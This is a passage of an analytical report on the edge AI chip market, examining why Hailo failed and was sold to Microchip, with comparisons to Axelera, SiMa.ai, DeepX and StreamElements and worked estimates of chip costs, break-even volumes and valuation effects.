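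Untether's closure points to a problem for all independents. AMD hired many of Untether's engineers, and Untether told customers it would stop supplying and supporting its chips. A manufacturer that plans to build a machine for ten years has good reason to fear this, and can avoid the risk by using the NPU from its main supplier. *South Korean NPU startups face validation hurdle in push for global sales* (Chiang, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in South Korea, where startups have working chips but too little experience at scale to convince global customers.

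Blaize, another edge AI chipmaker, completed a SPAC merger, as Hailo tried to do in 2026. The deal valued Blaize at $1.2 billion, but its shares lost more than half their value within months. That probably made investors warier of similar mergers with other edge AI chipmakers.

### Why investors still backed Axelera

In the week Hailo's sale closed, Peddie wrote that Axelera had just reported a new investment round of more than $100 million. This appears to be a mistake. Axelera announced its last known round on February 24, according to SiliconANGLE's *Edge AI chip startup Axelera AI raises $250M+ funding round* (2026). Its news in mid-September was a product launch, which Peddie covered in *Axelera brings Europa into enterprise inference* (2026). Two days after the launch, IO+'s *2026’s biggest Dutch funding rounds all point to AI* (2026) attributed that week's big round to Euclyd, another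 Dutch company, which designs data-center systems. The February round was still the latest in the list of Axelera's funding that Dina (2026) gave in November in *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M*.

However, Axelera raised more than $250 million in February 2026 from backers including BlackRock and Samsung's venture arm, while Hailo was running out of money and relying partly on its loan from Delek.

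One reason is that Axelera is European. The European Innovation Council's *Congratulations to Axelera AI, securing more than €200 million funding* (2026) notes that the EU's investment fund took part in the round. Axelera's chief executive, Fabrizio Del Maffeo, says in Ward-Foxton's *Axelera Raises $250M in Largest EU Semi Round Ever* (2026) that investors increasingly recognize Europe's AI talent. EU governments want to rely less on foreign chips, and Dina reports that Axelera is seeking hundreds of millions of dollars in further grants. Hailo had no comparable source of public money, although the Israeli Ministry of Defense took an interest in its rescue.

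Axelera is also moving toward larger machines. Its first chip, Metis, performs 214 trillion operations per second at about 10 watts. That speed is well above what most built-in NPUs offer and eight times the Hailo-8's rating, though Metis uses four times as much power as the Hailo-8. The newer Europa chip comes on a compact card and on a server card with four chips. Axelera is developing another chip, Titania, for data centers and supercomputers, with an EU grant of up to €61.6 million.

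The argument against separate accelerators mostly does not apply to servers. They have slots for extra cards, ample power and main processors that are not built to run large neural networks on their own, so buyers expect to add accelerators. Axelera's move toward servers fits the explanation, because a company with plenty of room for its chips in cameras and robots would have less reason to leave those markets, though the data-center market is large enough to attract any chipmaker.

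Axelera reported 500 customers in February and more than 600 in September, numbers similar to those Hailo used to publish. IO+'s *Axelera AI targets IPO within three to five years* (2026) says that Axelera still has to turn first deployments into larger, repeat orders. Hailo never got such orders on the scale it needed.

### SiMa.ai and DeepX

SiMa.ai, another edge AI chipmaker, announced a $150 million round on September 28, 2026, a week after Hailo's sale closed. The round brought its total to $500 million, according to Evertiq's *SiMa.ai raises $150 million in Series C to scale Physical AI* (2026). Before it, SiMa.ai had raised about $350 million, nearly the same as Hailo's lifetime total.

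SiMa.ai fits the explanation well because its main product, Modalix, is an SoC that a robot maker can use as the main processor instead of adding it alongside another. SiMa.ai also sells modules that fit sockets designed for Nvidia's, so customers don't need a new circuit board. Koetsier (2026) reports in *AI Eating The World* that, according to SiMa.ai's chief executive, the company's chips deliver twice the performance of comparable Jetson Orin products at a fifth of the power. No independent test supports that tenfold efficiency advantage. Koetsier also reports that SiMa.ai's revenue quadrupled from 2024 to 2025, but this growth is hard to interpret because the starting amount is undisclosed.

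SiMa.ai's customers have to be willing to replace Nvidia's software as well as its hardware, so much of the new money will go into development tools. The rest will help pay for the company's next chip, which is due in 2028 according to *SiMa.ai raises $150m at $1.45bn valuation to rival Nvidia at the edge* (Dina, 2026).

The explanation fits DeepX least well. Its DX-M1 is a separate accelerator much like the Hailo-8, and DEEPX (2026) announced in June that the equipment maker Sixfab was using its technology in an add-on board for the Raspberry Pi, one of Hailo's markets. Yet on August 3, ten days after Hailo agreed to be sold, DeepX had a valuation of $2.2 billion, four times its previous one.

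That valuation is based on very little money. Dina (2026), in *DeepX hits $2.2bn on chips that run AI outside the data centre*, reports that the first part of the round raised about $29 million, or 1.3% of the valuation, from two existing investors. DeepX was in talks to raise up to $209 million more by September. It will need much of that, since The Korea Herald's *DeepX bets $100M on new AI chip using Samsung technology* (2026) puts the cost of its next chip, the DX-M2, at more than $100 million.

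DeepX designed the DX-M2 to run generative models at about 5 watts. According to Nam (2026), in *Korean NPU maker DEEPX's new chip wins CES Innovation Award*, the company expects the first samples in March 2027, small production shipments late that year, and full production in 2028. Until then, DeepX has to rely on DX-M1 sales and its investors' money, much as Hailo relied on Hailo-8 sales and investors before the Hailo-10H.

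These rounds show that investors were still backing edge AI chips in 2026, so a general loss of interest can't explain why Hailo failed to raise money. SiMa.ai and Axelera each raised more than Hailo needed, though Schwiger may be right that Nvidia's rise drew capital across the industry away from edge companies and toward data centers. The rounds don't prove that customers want separate accelerators, since Hailo's own last big round came only about two years before it sought a buyer.

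### Can independents survive?

Peddie's research firm tracks 181 companies that make AI processors, with 328 products between them. Startups in the field have raised more than $30 billion. Fourteen have filed for a stock-market listing, 25 have found a buyer and two have shut down. Peddie thinks there are too many companies for all of them to survive.

The low number of closures may give too favorable an impression. Hailo's and Kinara's sales both count as acquisitions, although Kinara's investors made several times their money and Hailo's probably lost most of theirs. Failed companies usually have engineers and patents that somebody will buy cheaply, so many failures will appear among the 25 acquisitions. The count also includes data-center companies such as Euclyd, which don't compete with an NPU inside a camera's processor.

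For edge devices, Peddie asks whether the embedded market, meaning chips that go inside other products, can support independent companies. With Kinara and Hailo sold, Peddie counts three independents left and four large chipmakers that might buy them. Two sales in 18 months are too few to establish a rule, but both buyers already sold processors to the same kinds of customers, as one would expect if separate NPUs are worth more as part of a larger product range.

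### What would refute the explanation

The explanation would be wrong, at least in its strong form, if an independent company made a lasting profit from separate accelerators in edge devices. The company would have to pay for its next chip out of sales instead of new investment, and most of those sales would have to be for products that use another supplier's main processor. Neither a high valuation nor a sale to a large chipmaker would be enough to disprove the explanation.

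DeepX is the best test because its business is closest to Hailo's. If the DX-M2 sells in large numbers to makers of robots and industrial equipment in 2028 and 2029, and DeepX can support itself on those sales, there was room for a separate chip and Hailo failed to take it. If DeepX instead starts selling SoCs, moves into servers or joins a larger chipmaker, the explanation will look stronger.

Axelera's success would be evidence against the explanation only if its revenue came from chips for cameras, robots and factory machines. Revenue from servers would be weak evidence about Hailo's market. If SiMa.ai fails with an SoC in the market where it has tried to replace Nvidia, then choosing an SoC over an accelerator was not enough to save an edge AI startup.

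The best evidence will probably come from a stock-market listing, since a listed company has to publish its revenue. Del Maffeo wants to list Axelera in North America within three to five years, or between 2029 and 2031.

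## The explanation that chips cost too much and investors paid too much

Hailo had to pay for each new chip years before it knew how well the chip would sell. Sources told Globes that a new generation of chips costs a company tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, and that after ChatGPT came out, most chip investment went to data centers. On this account, Hailo needed more capital than anyone would give an edge AI company.

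CTech makes a separate claim about the price investors paid for Hailo's shares. It describes a "funded growth trap", in which low interest rates led investors to overvalue startups, and the high valuations later made it hard for the startups to raise more money. High chip costs and overvaluation often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

### The cost of one generation

Chip designers separate the costs they pay once per design from those they pay for every chip. In a teaching example from the University of Cambridge, the one-off costs come to about $8 million, which covers ten hardware engineers for six months, 20 software engineers for a year and a set of manufacturing masks. Software accounts for nearly half of the total.

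A chip like the Hailo-8 costs more. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it on a 16-nanometer process, according to EEJournal. Smaller numbers mean newer processes with finer circuits. The 16-nanometer process was already several years old when Hailo launched the chip, which kept the cost down. VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022) repeats figures from executives at the US chipmaker Marvell, who put the cost of designing a chip at $42.8 million for 28 nanometers, not much more for 16, and $249 million for 7.

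These figures are probably too high for a startup. Marvell's figure for a 2-nanometer chip, $724 million, is almost identical to one from the consultancy International Business Strategies, so the whole series probably comes from that firm. Shilov writes in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that the consultancy assumes a fairly large chip from a company that has to develop everything itself. Startups usually design something smaller and license what they can.

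According to Joshi's *Hailo Releases Second-Generation Chip*, Hailo licensed one Arm processor core for the Hailo-8 and four larger ones for the Hailo-15, which also has a signal processor from Cadence. The fees are private, but Olofsson (2014), founder of the chip startup Adapteva, put royalties on licensed circuits at up to $2 per chip.

The engineers also need software to lay out the circuits. Siemens' *Hailo pushes utilization boundaries during physical implementation* describes how Hailo used a Siemens program to fill 90% of the available area, which is very dense. Plants charge by the wafer, the silicon disc that holds many copies of a chip, so a smaller chip is cheaper to make.

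Before manufacturing, engineers check that the design works as intended. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* says this verification takes up to 70% of a project's effort. The plant then needs a set of masks, which work like stencils to transfer the design onto the wafer. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* says a set costs more than $1 million at 28 nanometers and more than $10 million at 7, so a 16-nanometer set probably costs a few million. If the first test chips have a fault that software can't work around, the company has to buy at least some new masks and wait months for the next batch.

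Software usually costs much more than masks. It accounts for $314 million, or 43%, of the $725 million estimate for a 2-nanometer chip. The same share of a $43 million design would be about $19 million. Hailo also had to pay for software and support after each launch because customers kept bringing new neural networks to convert.

Hailo has not published the cost of any of its chips, but its fundraising gives upper limits. Techtime's *Hailo Prepares for Mass Production of its AI Chips* (2019) reported that Hailo had raised about $24 million and had around 65 employees a few months after launching the Hailo-8. *Details of Hailo AI Edge Accelerator Emerge* (Ward-Foxton, 2019) put the total raised at $21 million. Hailo therefore spent no more than about $24 million getting to its first chips.

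Mass production took longer and cost more. Danon had planned it for 2020, but it began in 2021, when Hailo had raised $88 million in total. An assumed cost of $50 million per chip generation is below that total and consistent with the "tens of millions" in Globes. "Hundreds of millions" would be more typical of newer manufacturing processes.

### How many chips Hailo had to sell

The break-even point is the number of chips a company must sell to recover the one-off cost:

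chips needed = cost of one generation ÷ gross profit per chip

Gross profit is the selling price minus the cost of making, packaging and testing the chip. If Hailo made a gross profit of $20 on each chip, it needed to sell 2.5 million chips to recover $50 million. That is five times the 500,000 accelerators it had reported selling in total.

Both inputs are assumptions, so the table shows how the result changes with each.

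| Cost of one generation | $10 gross profit per chip | $20 gross profit per chip | $40 gross profit per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $25 million | 2.5 million chips | 1.25 million chips | 625,000 chips |
| $50 million | 5 million chips | 2.5 million chips | 1.25 million chips |
| $100 million | 10 million chips | 5 million chips | 2.5 million chips |

Even the most favorable combination requires more chips than the 500,000 Hailo sold. Those sales were also spread over more than one design, so each design sold fewer. To recover $50 million from 500,000 chips, Hailo would have needed a gross profit of $100 on each, more than the retail price of the first Raspberry Pi kit with a Hailo chip.

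The calculation ignores the wait. Suppose investors want a return of 20% a year and the money comes back four years after Hailo spends it. They then need about twice as much:

$50 million × 1.2⁴ = $104 million

At $20 per chip, that takes 5.2 million sales.

The calculation also leaves out the staff who sell and support finished chips. Another way to do it is to start from the whole payroll, about $75 million a year by the earlier estimate. Hailo would have needed to sell 3.75 million chips a year to cover that, but it had averaged about 100,000. (The payroll includes the engineers who design new chips, so the two results shouldn't be added together.)

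Low sales also make each chip more expensive. Olofsson estimated that the cost per chip can be two to ten times higher for a run of 10,000 than for one of 10 million. Hailo couldn't easily make up for this by charging more, at least for cameras. Joshi described the security camera market as crowded and under intense price pressure, and Hailo as a late entrant.

### Manufacturing prices in Taiwan

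Globes's sources also blamed rising prices at Taiwanese plants, where makers of AI processors were competing for capacity. Higher prices would have hurt Hailo, but probably not very much. If Hailo sold a chip for $40 that cost $20 to make, a 20% rise in manufacturing costs would have cut its gross profit to $16 and raised the break-even point from 2.5 million chips to 3.1 million. If TSMC had made the chips for free, Hailo would still have needed to sell 1.25 million to break even.

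The best-documented increases are also for newer processes than the 16-nanometer one Hailo used for the Hailo-8. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that building capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs about $16 billion at TSMC's 5-nanometer generation and $28 billion to $30 billion at its newest ones. A 16-nanometer plant is much older. Its owner may still raise prices when demand is high, but nobody has published what Hailo paid.

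### Did investors leave the edge?

Venture capital was plentiful overall when Hailo ran out of money. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) reported $332.9 billion of investment worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, a record, although $122 billion of it went to OpenAI. Another $227.4 billion followed in the second quarter.

Chip startups got more money too. Semiconductor Engineering's *Startup Funding* counted 80 that raised $8.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 75 that raised $1.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025. The average per company rose from about $25 million to $105 million, though a few very large rounds account for much of the increase.

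Most of the new money went to chips for data centers. *What are the fundraising trends in the AI chip market?* (2026), by the market research seller New Market Pitch, estimates that funding for data-center AI chips rose from $2.0 billion in 2024 to $5.3 billion in 2025. Semiconductor Engineering also found that investors in AI hardware favored data centers in the last quarter of 2025, when Hailo was probably running short of cash.

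Edge chip startups raised much less than data-center chip startups. In the third quarter of 2025, SiMa.ai raised $85 million for edge chips while Groq raised $750 million for data-center chips, according to New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the semiconductor industry*. Axelera's $250 million round in early 2026 was about 3% of what chip startups raised that quarter.

But a small share of a much larger total can still be a lot of money. Axelera and SiMa.ai together raised about $400 million in their 2026 rounds, more than Hailo raised in total, although Axelera also makes data-center products. There is no comparable total for edge chips in 2024 and 2025, so it is unclear whether funding for them grew or shrank.

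Investors do seem to have become more demanding. New Market Pitch's *What are the top startups in the semiconductor industry?* describes edge AI as "still alive, but the proof bar is much higher". Hailo was raising money after five years of production, with sales far below its old forecasts, so such investors would have been especially hard to convince. The shift to data centers probably made its last fundraising attempt harder, but not impossible.

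### Why a high valuation can block the next round

A "down round" is a sale of new shares at a lower price than in the company's previous round. The most obvious drawback for existing owners is dilution, which leaves them with a smaller percentage of the company. If Hailo had raised $100 million at a valuation of $1.2 billion before the new money, the new investors would have received 7.7% of the company. They would have received 18% at the $455 million valuation implied by Delek's accounts, and half at a valuation of $100 million.

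Contracts can make the dilution worse. Venture investors often have anti-dilution rights, which give them extra shares if the company later sells shares at a lower price than they paid. The harshest version, a full ratchet, gives them as many shares as their original investment would have bought at the new price.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and its latest investors paid $120 million for 10 million of them, or $12 each. If the company then sells shares at $4, a full ratchet triples those investors' holding to 30 million. The other owners still have 90 million shares, but their stake falls from 90% to 75%, even before counting the new investors' shares. If the new investors put in $100 million, they get 25 million shares, and the other owners' stake falls to 62%. Most contracts use a milder formula. Hailo's terms are not public.

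Liquidation preferences add to the problem. If all of Hailo's investors had them, the founders and employees would have received nothing from a sale below $344 million. Another $100 million of preferred shares would have raised that threshold to $444 million. Engineers whose shares are unlikely to pay out have less reason to stay, and a new investor in a chip company is paying largely for its engineers.

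Existing shareholders may also want to avoid a new, lower share price because they would have to report a loss. A loan brings in cash without setting a share price. Hailo borrowed from Delek in January 2026, but Delek probably didn't choose a loan to avoid reporting a loss, since it cut the value of its Hailo shares in its 2025 accounts.

The SPAC plan is also the best evidence against the idea that Hailo's $1.2 billion valuation kept it from accepting a lower price. By March 2026 Hailo was willing to merge at about half that valuation or less, so its owners were no longer holding out for the full amount. The old valuation could still have hurt the company in 2025, if Hailo put off raising money at a lower valuation until it was too late. No source reports that it turned down an offer of that kind.

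### StreamElements

CTech's other example of the trap is StreamElements, an Israeli company that makes software for people who broadcast live video, mostly of video games. Its tools are free, and it earned money by connecting broadcasters with sponsors. The number of broadcasters using its tools grew from 700,000 at the end of 2020 to 1.2 million a year later, according to Globes' *The rise and fall of StreamElements*.

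In 2021 StreamElements raised $100 million in a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. CTech puts its total funding at $111 million. Repeated layoffs then cut its staff from 220 to just over 40. In the summer of 2026 the gaming equipment maker Razer bought its assets for an estimated tens of millions of dollars.

Razer did not take on StreamElements' old debts. CTech's *Razer acquires StreamElements in rescue deal after months of uncertainty* reports that the debts stayed with StreamElements' former holding company, and that part of the purchase price would go to paying broadcasters what they were owed.

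The two companies had similar endings, although StreamElements never had to pay for a chip, so this kind of failure does not require high hardware costs. But StreamElements also had an ordinary business problem. Much of its income came from advertising by mobile game publishers and food delivery companies, which cut their spending or moved it elsewhere after the pandemic. Twitch, the streaming site it relied on most, also weakened. GamesBeat's *StreamElements prepares to shut down website and creator platform* notes that StreamElements never announced a profit and that its sponsorship business did not grow enough to justify the investment.

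StreamElements might have failed at any valuation, because a lower share price in 2021 would not have kept its advertisers. CTech also picked two companies that had already failed. A fair test would compare the later results of all Israeli startups that raised money at high valuations in 2021 with those of startups that raised at lower ones.

### The 2024 round

StreamElements raised nearly all its money while interest rates were close to zero, but Hailo did not. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022 and had taken them above 5% by mid-2023. Houlihan Lokey's *Growth Equity Valuation Israel Snapshot* (2023) described frozen markets for stock listings and acquisitions that summer, with a large gap between the prices buyers offered and sellers wanted. Yet in April 2024 Hailo raised $120 million, about a third of its lifetime total, at a higher reported valuation than in 2021.

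This is a problem for the simple version of CTech's argument. Cheap money may explain Hailo's 2021 valuation, but it can't directly explain the 2024 one. The high price in 2021 also didn't stop Hailo from raising more money.

The argument still partly holds, because many of the 2024 investors had already backed Hailo. Startupim, a company database, lists nine participants, and at least four (Delek, Agmon, OurCrowd and Poalim Equity) were existing investors. Existing shareholders have a reason to accept a high price, since it supports the reported value of the shares they already own. The 2024 valuation is therefore weaker evidence of what an outsider would have paid. Excitement about generative AI probably also raised the price, since Hailo announced the Hailo-10, its generative AI chip, along with the round.

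The high valuation may have hurt Hailo more by raising its spending. CTech argues that such valuations create expectations of rapid growth, and Hailo grew from about 65 employees in 2019 to about 300 at the start of 2026. With 150 employees, roughly its size in late 2021, its payroll would have been $37.5 million a year instead of $75 million, and the $120 million would have lasted until about mid-2027. A company that size might not have developed the Hailo-10H, but it would have had more time to sell its existing chips.

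### Low revenue came first

High costs and scarce capital ruin a company only if it doesn't sell enough. One of Globes's sources said that the hard decisions come when "there are no sales that cover the investment" and no new funding. If Hailo had brought in the $190 million in revenue it reportedly expected in 2024, and half of that had been gross profit, it would have had $95 million to cover a payroll of about $75 million. It could have paid for most of its next chip from sales, whatever investors thought of edge AI.

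The cost of chips therefore can't explain Hailo's failure by itself. The low sales must have had another cause, such as slow customers or too little room for a separate chip. But the cost does explain why low sales were so dangerous. A software company with few customers can cut its staff and keep selling the same product for years, but a chip company that stops designing new chips will soon have only outdated ones to sell.

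A cash shortage can also reduce sales, because customers avoid a supplier that may close. But Hailo's troubles became public only in 2026, after about five years of mass production, so that effect can explain only a small part of its low lifetime sales.

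## Why Microchip bought Hailo, and the doubts

Microchip could fix two of the problems that ruined Hailo. It earns enough to wait years for customers to finish their products, and it already sells other chips to many companies in Hailo's markets. It is less certain that those companies want AI vision chips.

### Microchip's case

Microchip said in July that buying Hailo would add dedicated AI processors and camera SoCs to its range. Mark Reiten, a senior corporate vice president, said these products would complement Microchip's own processors, FPGAs and parts for networking, security and power. The idea is that a customer building a robot or a camera could then buy most of its chips from one supplier.

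Buying Hailo was also faster than designing such a chip. Hailo took about four years from its founding to mass-produce the Hailo-8, and it kept improving the software after that. Microchip got chips already in customers' products, a working compiler and thousands of developers who knew how to use it.

Hailo, in turn, got access to Microchip's customers. CTech quotes Danon as pointing to Microchip's "customer reach, channel scale and broad technology portfolio". In the chip industry, "channel" means the distributors that buy chips in bulk and resell them to companies too small for the chipmaker to serve directly.

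Peddie reports that when the deal closed, Sanghi said Hailo "strengthens our ability to deliver complete, production-ready platforms". A platform is usually a set of chips, software and circuit designs that the supplier has tested together. Sanghi had opened his prepared remarks on the August 6 earnings call, two weeks after the signing, with data centers and had not mentioned Hailo. This is weak evidence about his commitment to the purchase, because a chief executive would be unlikely to spend much of a call on one so small.

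### What Microchip already had

Microchip's customers could already run neural networks on its microcontrollers, but only small ones, such as one that detects unusual vibrations in a motor. Even a large microcontroller has only a few megabytes of memory, and the weights of ResNet-50 take up 25.6 megabytes at 8 bits each.

Larger networks ran on PolarFire, Microchip's family of mid-range FPGAs. In 2019 Microchip bought VectorBlox, whose software sets up part of the FPGA as a small neural-network processor and converts a trained network to run on it. This is flexible but not very fast, because an FPGA uses much of its area for reconfigurable wiring. The largest PolarFire has about 1,500 multiplier blocks. If each block does two 8-bit multiplications and two additions per clock cycle, at 500 million cycles a second, the peak rate is:

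1,500 × 4 × 500 million = 3 trillion operations per second

That is 3 TOPS, about a ninth of the Hailo-8's rating. A real design would achieve less, since it needs some of the FPGA for other work and usually runs at a slower clock.

Microchip tried to make these FPGAs run neural networks more efficiently by buying Neuronix AI Labs, which specialized in sparsity (Microchip, 2024). Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and engineers can often set them to exactly zero with little loss of accuracy. If three-quarters of a layer's weights are zero, a circuit that skips them does a quarter of the multiplications. Microchip wanted the technology for computer vision, including image classification and object detection, so it was already interested in Hailo's market two years before it bought Hailo.

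Microchip also licenses AI technology to other chip designers. Its subsidiary Silicon Storage Technology offers memBrain, which stores weights in flash memory cells and does the multiplication there. Like Hailo's technology, it is meant to avoid moving weights around. On September 15, six days before the Hailo deal closed, Microchip announced that AnalogAI had chosen memBrain for its first edge AI processors, according to Microchip's *Press Releases* page. Microchip could therefore collect fees from a competitor of Hailo.

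### Inside an inspection camera

A camera that checks parts on a conveyor belt shows where Hailo fits. The image sensor sends pixels to a chip that collects them and corrects the picture. A neural network, which could run on a Hailo chip, looks for scratches. If it finds one, a microcontroller opens an air valve at the right moment to blow the part off the belt. The camera reports the count over a network cable, which may also supply its power.

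| Job | Microchip's own part | Hailo's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting and correcting the picture | PolarFire FPGA | Hailo-15 |
| Running the neural network | PolarFire with VectorBlox, for modest networks | Hailo-8, Hailo-10H or Hailo-15 |
| Compressing video | PolarFire FPGA | Hailo-15 |
| Running the camera's main software | PolarFire version with built-in processors | Hailo-15 |
| Opening the air valve | Microcontroller | None |
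| Network connection and power over the cable | Ethernet and power-over-Ethernet chips | None |

Even before it bought Hailo, Microchip could supply almost everything except the lens and the image sensor. It already offered PolarFire designs for robots that included its own circuits for AI-assisted 4K video at 60 frames per second. But a maker that needed a large neural network had to buy an AI chip from another company.

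In November 2024 Microchip even released a product for that situation, a PolarFire board that collects data from several sensors and passes it to Nvidia's edge computers (Microchip, 2024). It updated the board in August 2026. In such a system, Microchip sells the connection and Nvidia sells the more valuable AI computer. With Hailo, Microchip can offer both, at least for jobs that don't need a Jetson's speed.

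A Hailo-8 could sit next to a PolarFire FPGA, and Microchip would sell both chips. But a Hailo-15 would take over most of what the FPGA does, so Microchip might replace its own more expensive part with a cheaper one. The FPGA would still be useful for sensors that the Hailo-15 can't connect to directly. For example, Microchip promotes PolarFire for medical, industrial and robotic cameras that use SLVS-EC, a fast link found on some Sony image sensors.

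### Do small customers buy vision processors?

The sales argument for the deal starts with Microchip's size: it had about 123,000 customers in 2024. In August 2026, Microchip (2026) said that about half of its business, including a "long tail" of small customers, went through distributors. That is roughly $740 million a quarter. Industrial equipment, aerospace and defense, and cars together made up 64% of its sales, and Hailo had tried to sell to all of these markets.

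Only a small share of these customers would have to buy Hailo's chips. At the $250,000 per employee assumed earlier, Hailo's 110 people cost $27.5 million a year. Suppose each chip brings in $20 of gross profit. The number of chips that would cover the payroll is:

$27.5 million ÷ $20 = 1.375 million chips a year

If Hailo's 100 current customers accounted for all of its sales over five years, each bought about 1,000 accelerators a year on average. At that rate, Microchip would need 1,375 of its customers, or 1.1%, to buy them. If each bought 5,000 a year, it would need 275.

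The goal is harder to reach than this suggests. A typical small customer buys a microcontroller that costs a few dollars or less, for a pump or a battery charger that has no camera. Even an industrial customer that makes both motor drives and inspection cameras may have separate engineering teams for them, and the team that buys Microchip's parts may have no use for Hailo's.

Microchip also knows less about these customers than about the large ones it serves directly. Sanghi said sales through distributors make it hard to track which market a chip ends up in. Microchip would need that information to find the customers that build cameras.

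Support is another problem. A microcontroller customer can mostly work from documents and sample code, while a customer with its own neural network may need help with quantization, unsupported operations and accuracy. Four weeks of help from a specialist who costs $250,000 a year would come to about $19,000, nearly all the gross profit from 1,000 chips. Microchip can avoid much of this cost by selling Hailo's ready-made modules with networks Hailo has already converted. Those would suit a shop that wants to count people, but not a manufacturer looking for an unusual defect.

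The most likely buyers are Microchip's existing vision customers, such as those that use PolarFire in industrial cameras. Microchip also sells connection chips for car cameras, and says Sunny Smartlead, a Chinese camera supplier, has put one in modules that carmakers use for prototypes. These companies already have engineers who work with cameras, and a Microchip salesperson can ask them which AI chip they use. Peddie expects that many of Hailo's customers already buy Microchip parts. If so, the introduction will be easier, but fewer customers will be new to either company.

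Microchip also needed to improve its relations with distributors and customers in 2026. Futurum Group's *Microchip Technology Q4 FY 2026 Revenue Beats Consensus With Data Center Wins* notes that management spent an unusual amount of its spring earnings call on distribution and repairing relationships. By August, Sanghi reported that the customer count was rising again. Distributors' sales had grown 17% in one quarter, although much of the growth came from customers that had used up their old stock.

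Hailo could also lose some sales under Microchip, because the host processor beside its accelerators often comes from one of Microchip's rivals. Semiconductor For You's *MicroSys Partners with Leading AI Chipmaker Hailo* describes how the computer-module maker MicroSys bundled Hailo's accelerator with its NXP-based boards. NXP now owns the NPU maker Kinara, so it has a strong reason to recommend its own NPU instead. Renesas, which had also offered its chips with Hailo's, competes with Microchip in microcontrollers.

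### Peddie's doubts about the fit

Peddie sees little technical connection between the two companies and thinks Microchip has grown mainly by buying product lines and selling them to the same customers. Microchip's past acquisitions support this view. It bought the analog chipmaker Micrel in 2015, the microcontroller maker Atmel in 2016 and Microsemi in 2018, the last for about $10 billion including debt. Of its earlier acquisitions, only VectorBlox and Neuronix were mainly about AI, and both were small.

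Peddie's main technical doubt concerns software. Microchip's microcontroller customers use programming tools called MPLAB, and its FPGA customers use VectorBlox for AI. He finds no obvious immediate link between either and Hailo. The engineers of the inspection camera might therefore need three sets of tools, and they would have to convert any network they had prepared for VectorBlox again with Hailo's compiler. Microchip could build a common program for the first steps, such as reading the network and reducing its numbers to 8 bits, but the later steps would stay separate because the circuits are so different.

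Peddie thinks Neuronix is a better match because a smaller network helps any chip. That is true if engineers remove whole groups of weights. If they only set scattered weights to zero, a chip that can't skip the zeros does as much work as before.

The benefit could be unusually large for the Hailo-8, which slowed down sharply on ResNet-101. If Neuronix's methods could remove about 40% of ResNet-101's weights, the network would be about the size of ResNet-50 and might fit on the chip. It could then run several times faster if it was still accurate enough, but Microchip has not shown that this works.

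Peddie expects Microchip to keep Hailo's chips as a separate line rather than put Hailo's NPU into new Microchip SoCs, though that remains possible. A separate line is hard to reconcile with Sanghi's talk of complete platforms. It would also do little about accelerators' main weakness, which is that device makers prefer an NPU inside the main processor. NXP can pair Kinara's NPUs with its popular application processors, but Microchip sells fewer processors powerful enough to host a Hailo-8 in a camera. If Peddie is right, the deal depends mostly on whether Microchip's distributors can sell Hailo's existing chips.

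### Keeping a chip on sale for decades

In Peddie's account, Microchip's real advantage is that it keeps products available for decades. This matters to makers of factory machines and military equipment, who may have to test and certify a whole system again if one chip becomes unavailable. It also answers one of the most serious objections to buying from Hailo in 2026, that the supplier might not survive the year.

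Microchip's inventory shows how it does this and what it costs. At the end of June it held $1.047 billion of stock, enough for 175 days of sales at its usual way of counting. Fourteen of those days were long-lived products whose outside manufacturers had closed the production lines. The value of that stock was about:

$1.047 billion × 14 ÷ 175 = $84 million

Microchip had bought or kept enough chips to keep supplying customers after production ended. It could do the same for the Hailo-8 if TSMC retired the process, as long as demand justified the stock.

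Some of Microchip's product lines have also survived more than one takeover. Microchip's *Featured Acquisitions* page still lists Actel, an FPGA maker that Microsemi bought in 2010, eight years before Microchip bought Microsemi.

But an AI chip is harder to keep useful than a microcontroller. Hailo's compiler has to work with new operating systems and new kinds of networks, so Microchip would need to keep software engineers working on an old chip. A certified inspection machine may well run the same network for ten years and not need these updates, but a security camera maker will probably want newer networks.

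The combination of long availability and low power is most valuable in defense. Aerospace and defense made up 16.7% of Microchip's June-quarter sales, and these sales had grown 45.6% in a year. *Microchip Q1 FY 2027 Earnings Beat* (Burke, 2026) describes the rise in defense orders as the early part of a rebuild lasting several years. Globes reported that Microchip wanted to use Hailo's technology in drones, among other products. A drone maker that already buys Microchip's parts would be a more natural buyer of Hailo's chips than most of Microchip's many small customers.

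### What Microchip has at stake

Microchip can easily afford for the Hailo purchase to fail. Microchip's adjusted free cash flow, roughly the cash left after running the business and buying equipment, was $478.6 million in the June quarter, and a price of $50 million would be about a tenth of that.

Keeping Hailo will probably cost more than buying it. At an assumed $250,000 per person per year, four years of payroll for 110 people would come to $110 million, more than the reported purchase price of tens of millions. Microchip would also have to pay for masks, licensed circuits and test chips if it wanted a successor to the Hailo-10H or Hailo-15. It could save money by merging sales and administration, but Hailo had already cut deeply there, and Microchip would still need engineers for the compiler and the next chip.

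Microchip could instead stop development and sell the existing chips for as long as customers want them. That would cost little and might be profitable, but it would leave Microchip with aging AI chips while NXP, Qualcomm and Ambarella released new ones.

Hailo has to compete for money inside Microchip with a data center business that is growing much faster. Microchip expected its data center sales to rise from $591 million in 2025 to about $1 billion in 2026. That increase of about $409 million is more than Hailo ever raised. Data center sales were about $254 million in the June quarter. By the earlier estimate, Hailo's accelerators had probably earned $15 million to $35 million over the company's whole life, which Microchip's data center business takes in about every one to two weeks at that rate.

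Manufacturing capacity is scarce too. Sanghi said in August that shortages at outside plants had spread to many products and that customers were waiting longer for chips. Microchip can probably negotiate better terms with TSMC than Hailo could. But if it has to choose which chips to make first, it will likely choose data center parts with confirmed orders.

Microchip also had about $5.1 billion in net debt at the end of June, or 2.85 times its yearly adjusted earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. That debt helps explain its stated preference for small acquisitions, and means that a weak year could put pressure on projects without near-term sales. Insider Monkey's *Microchip’s Earnings Rebound Meets a Softer Outlook* already described the outlook as weaker after the November results.

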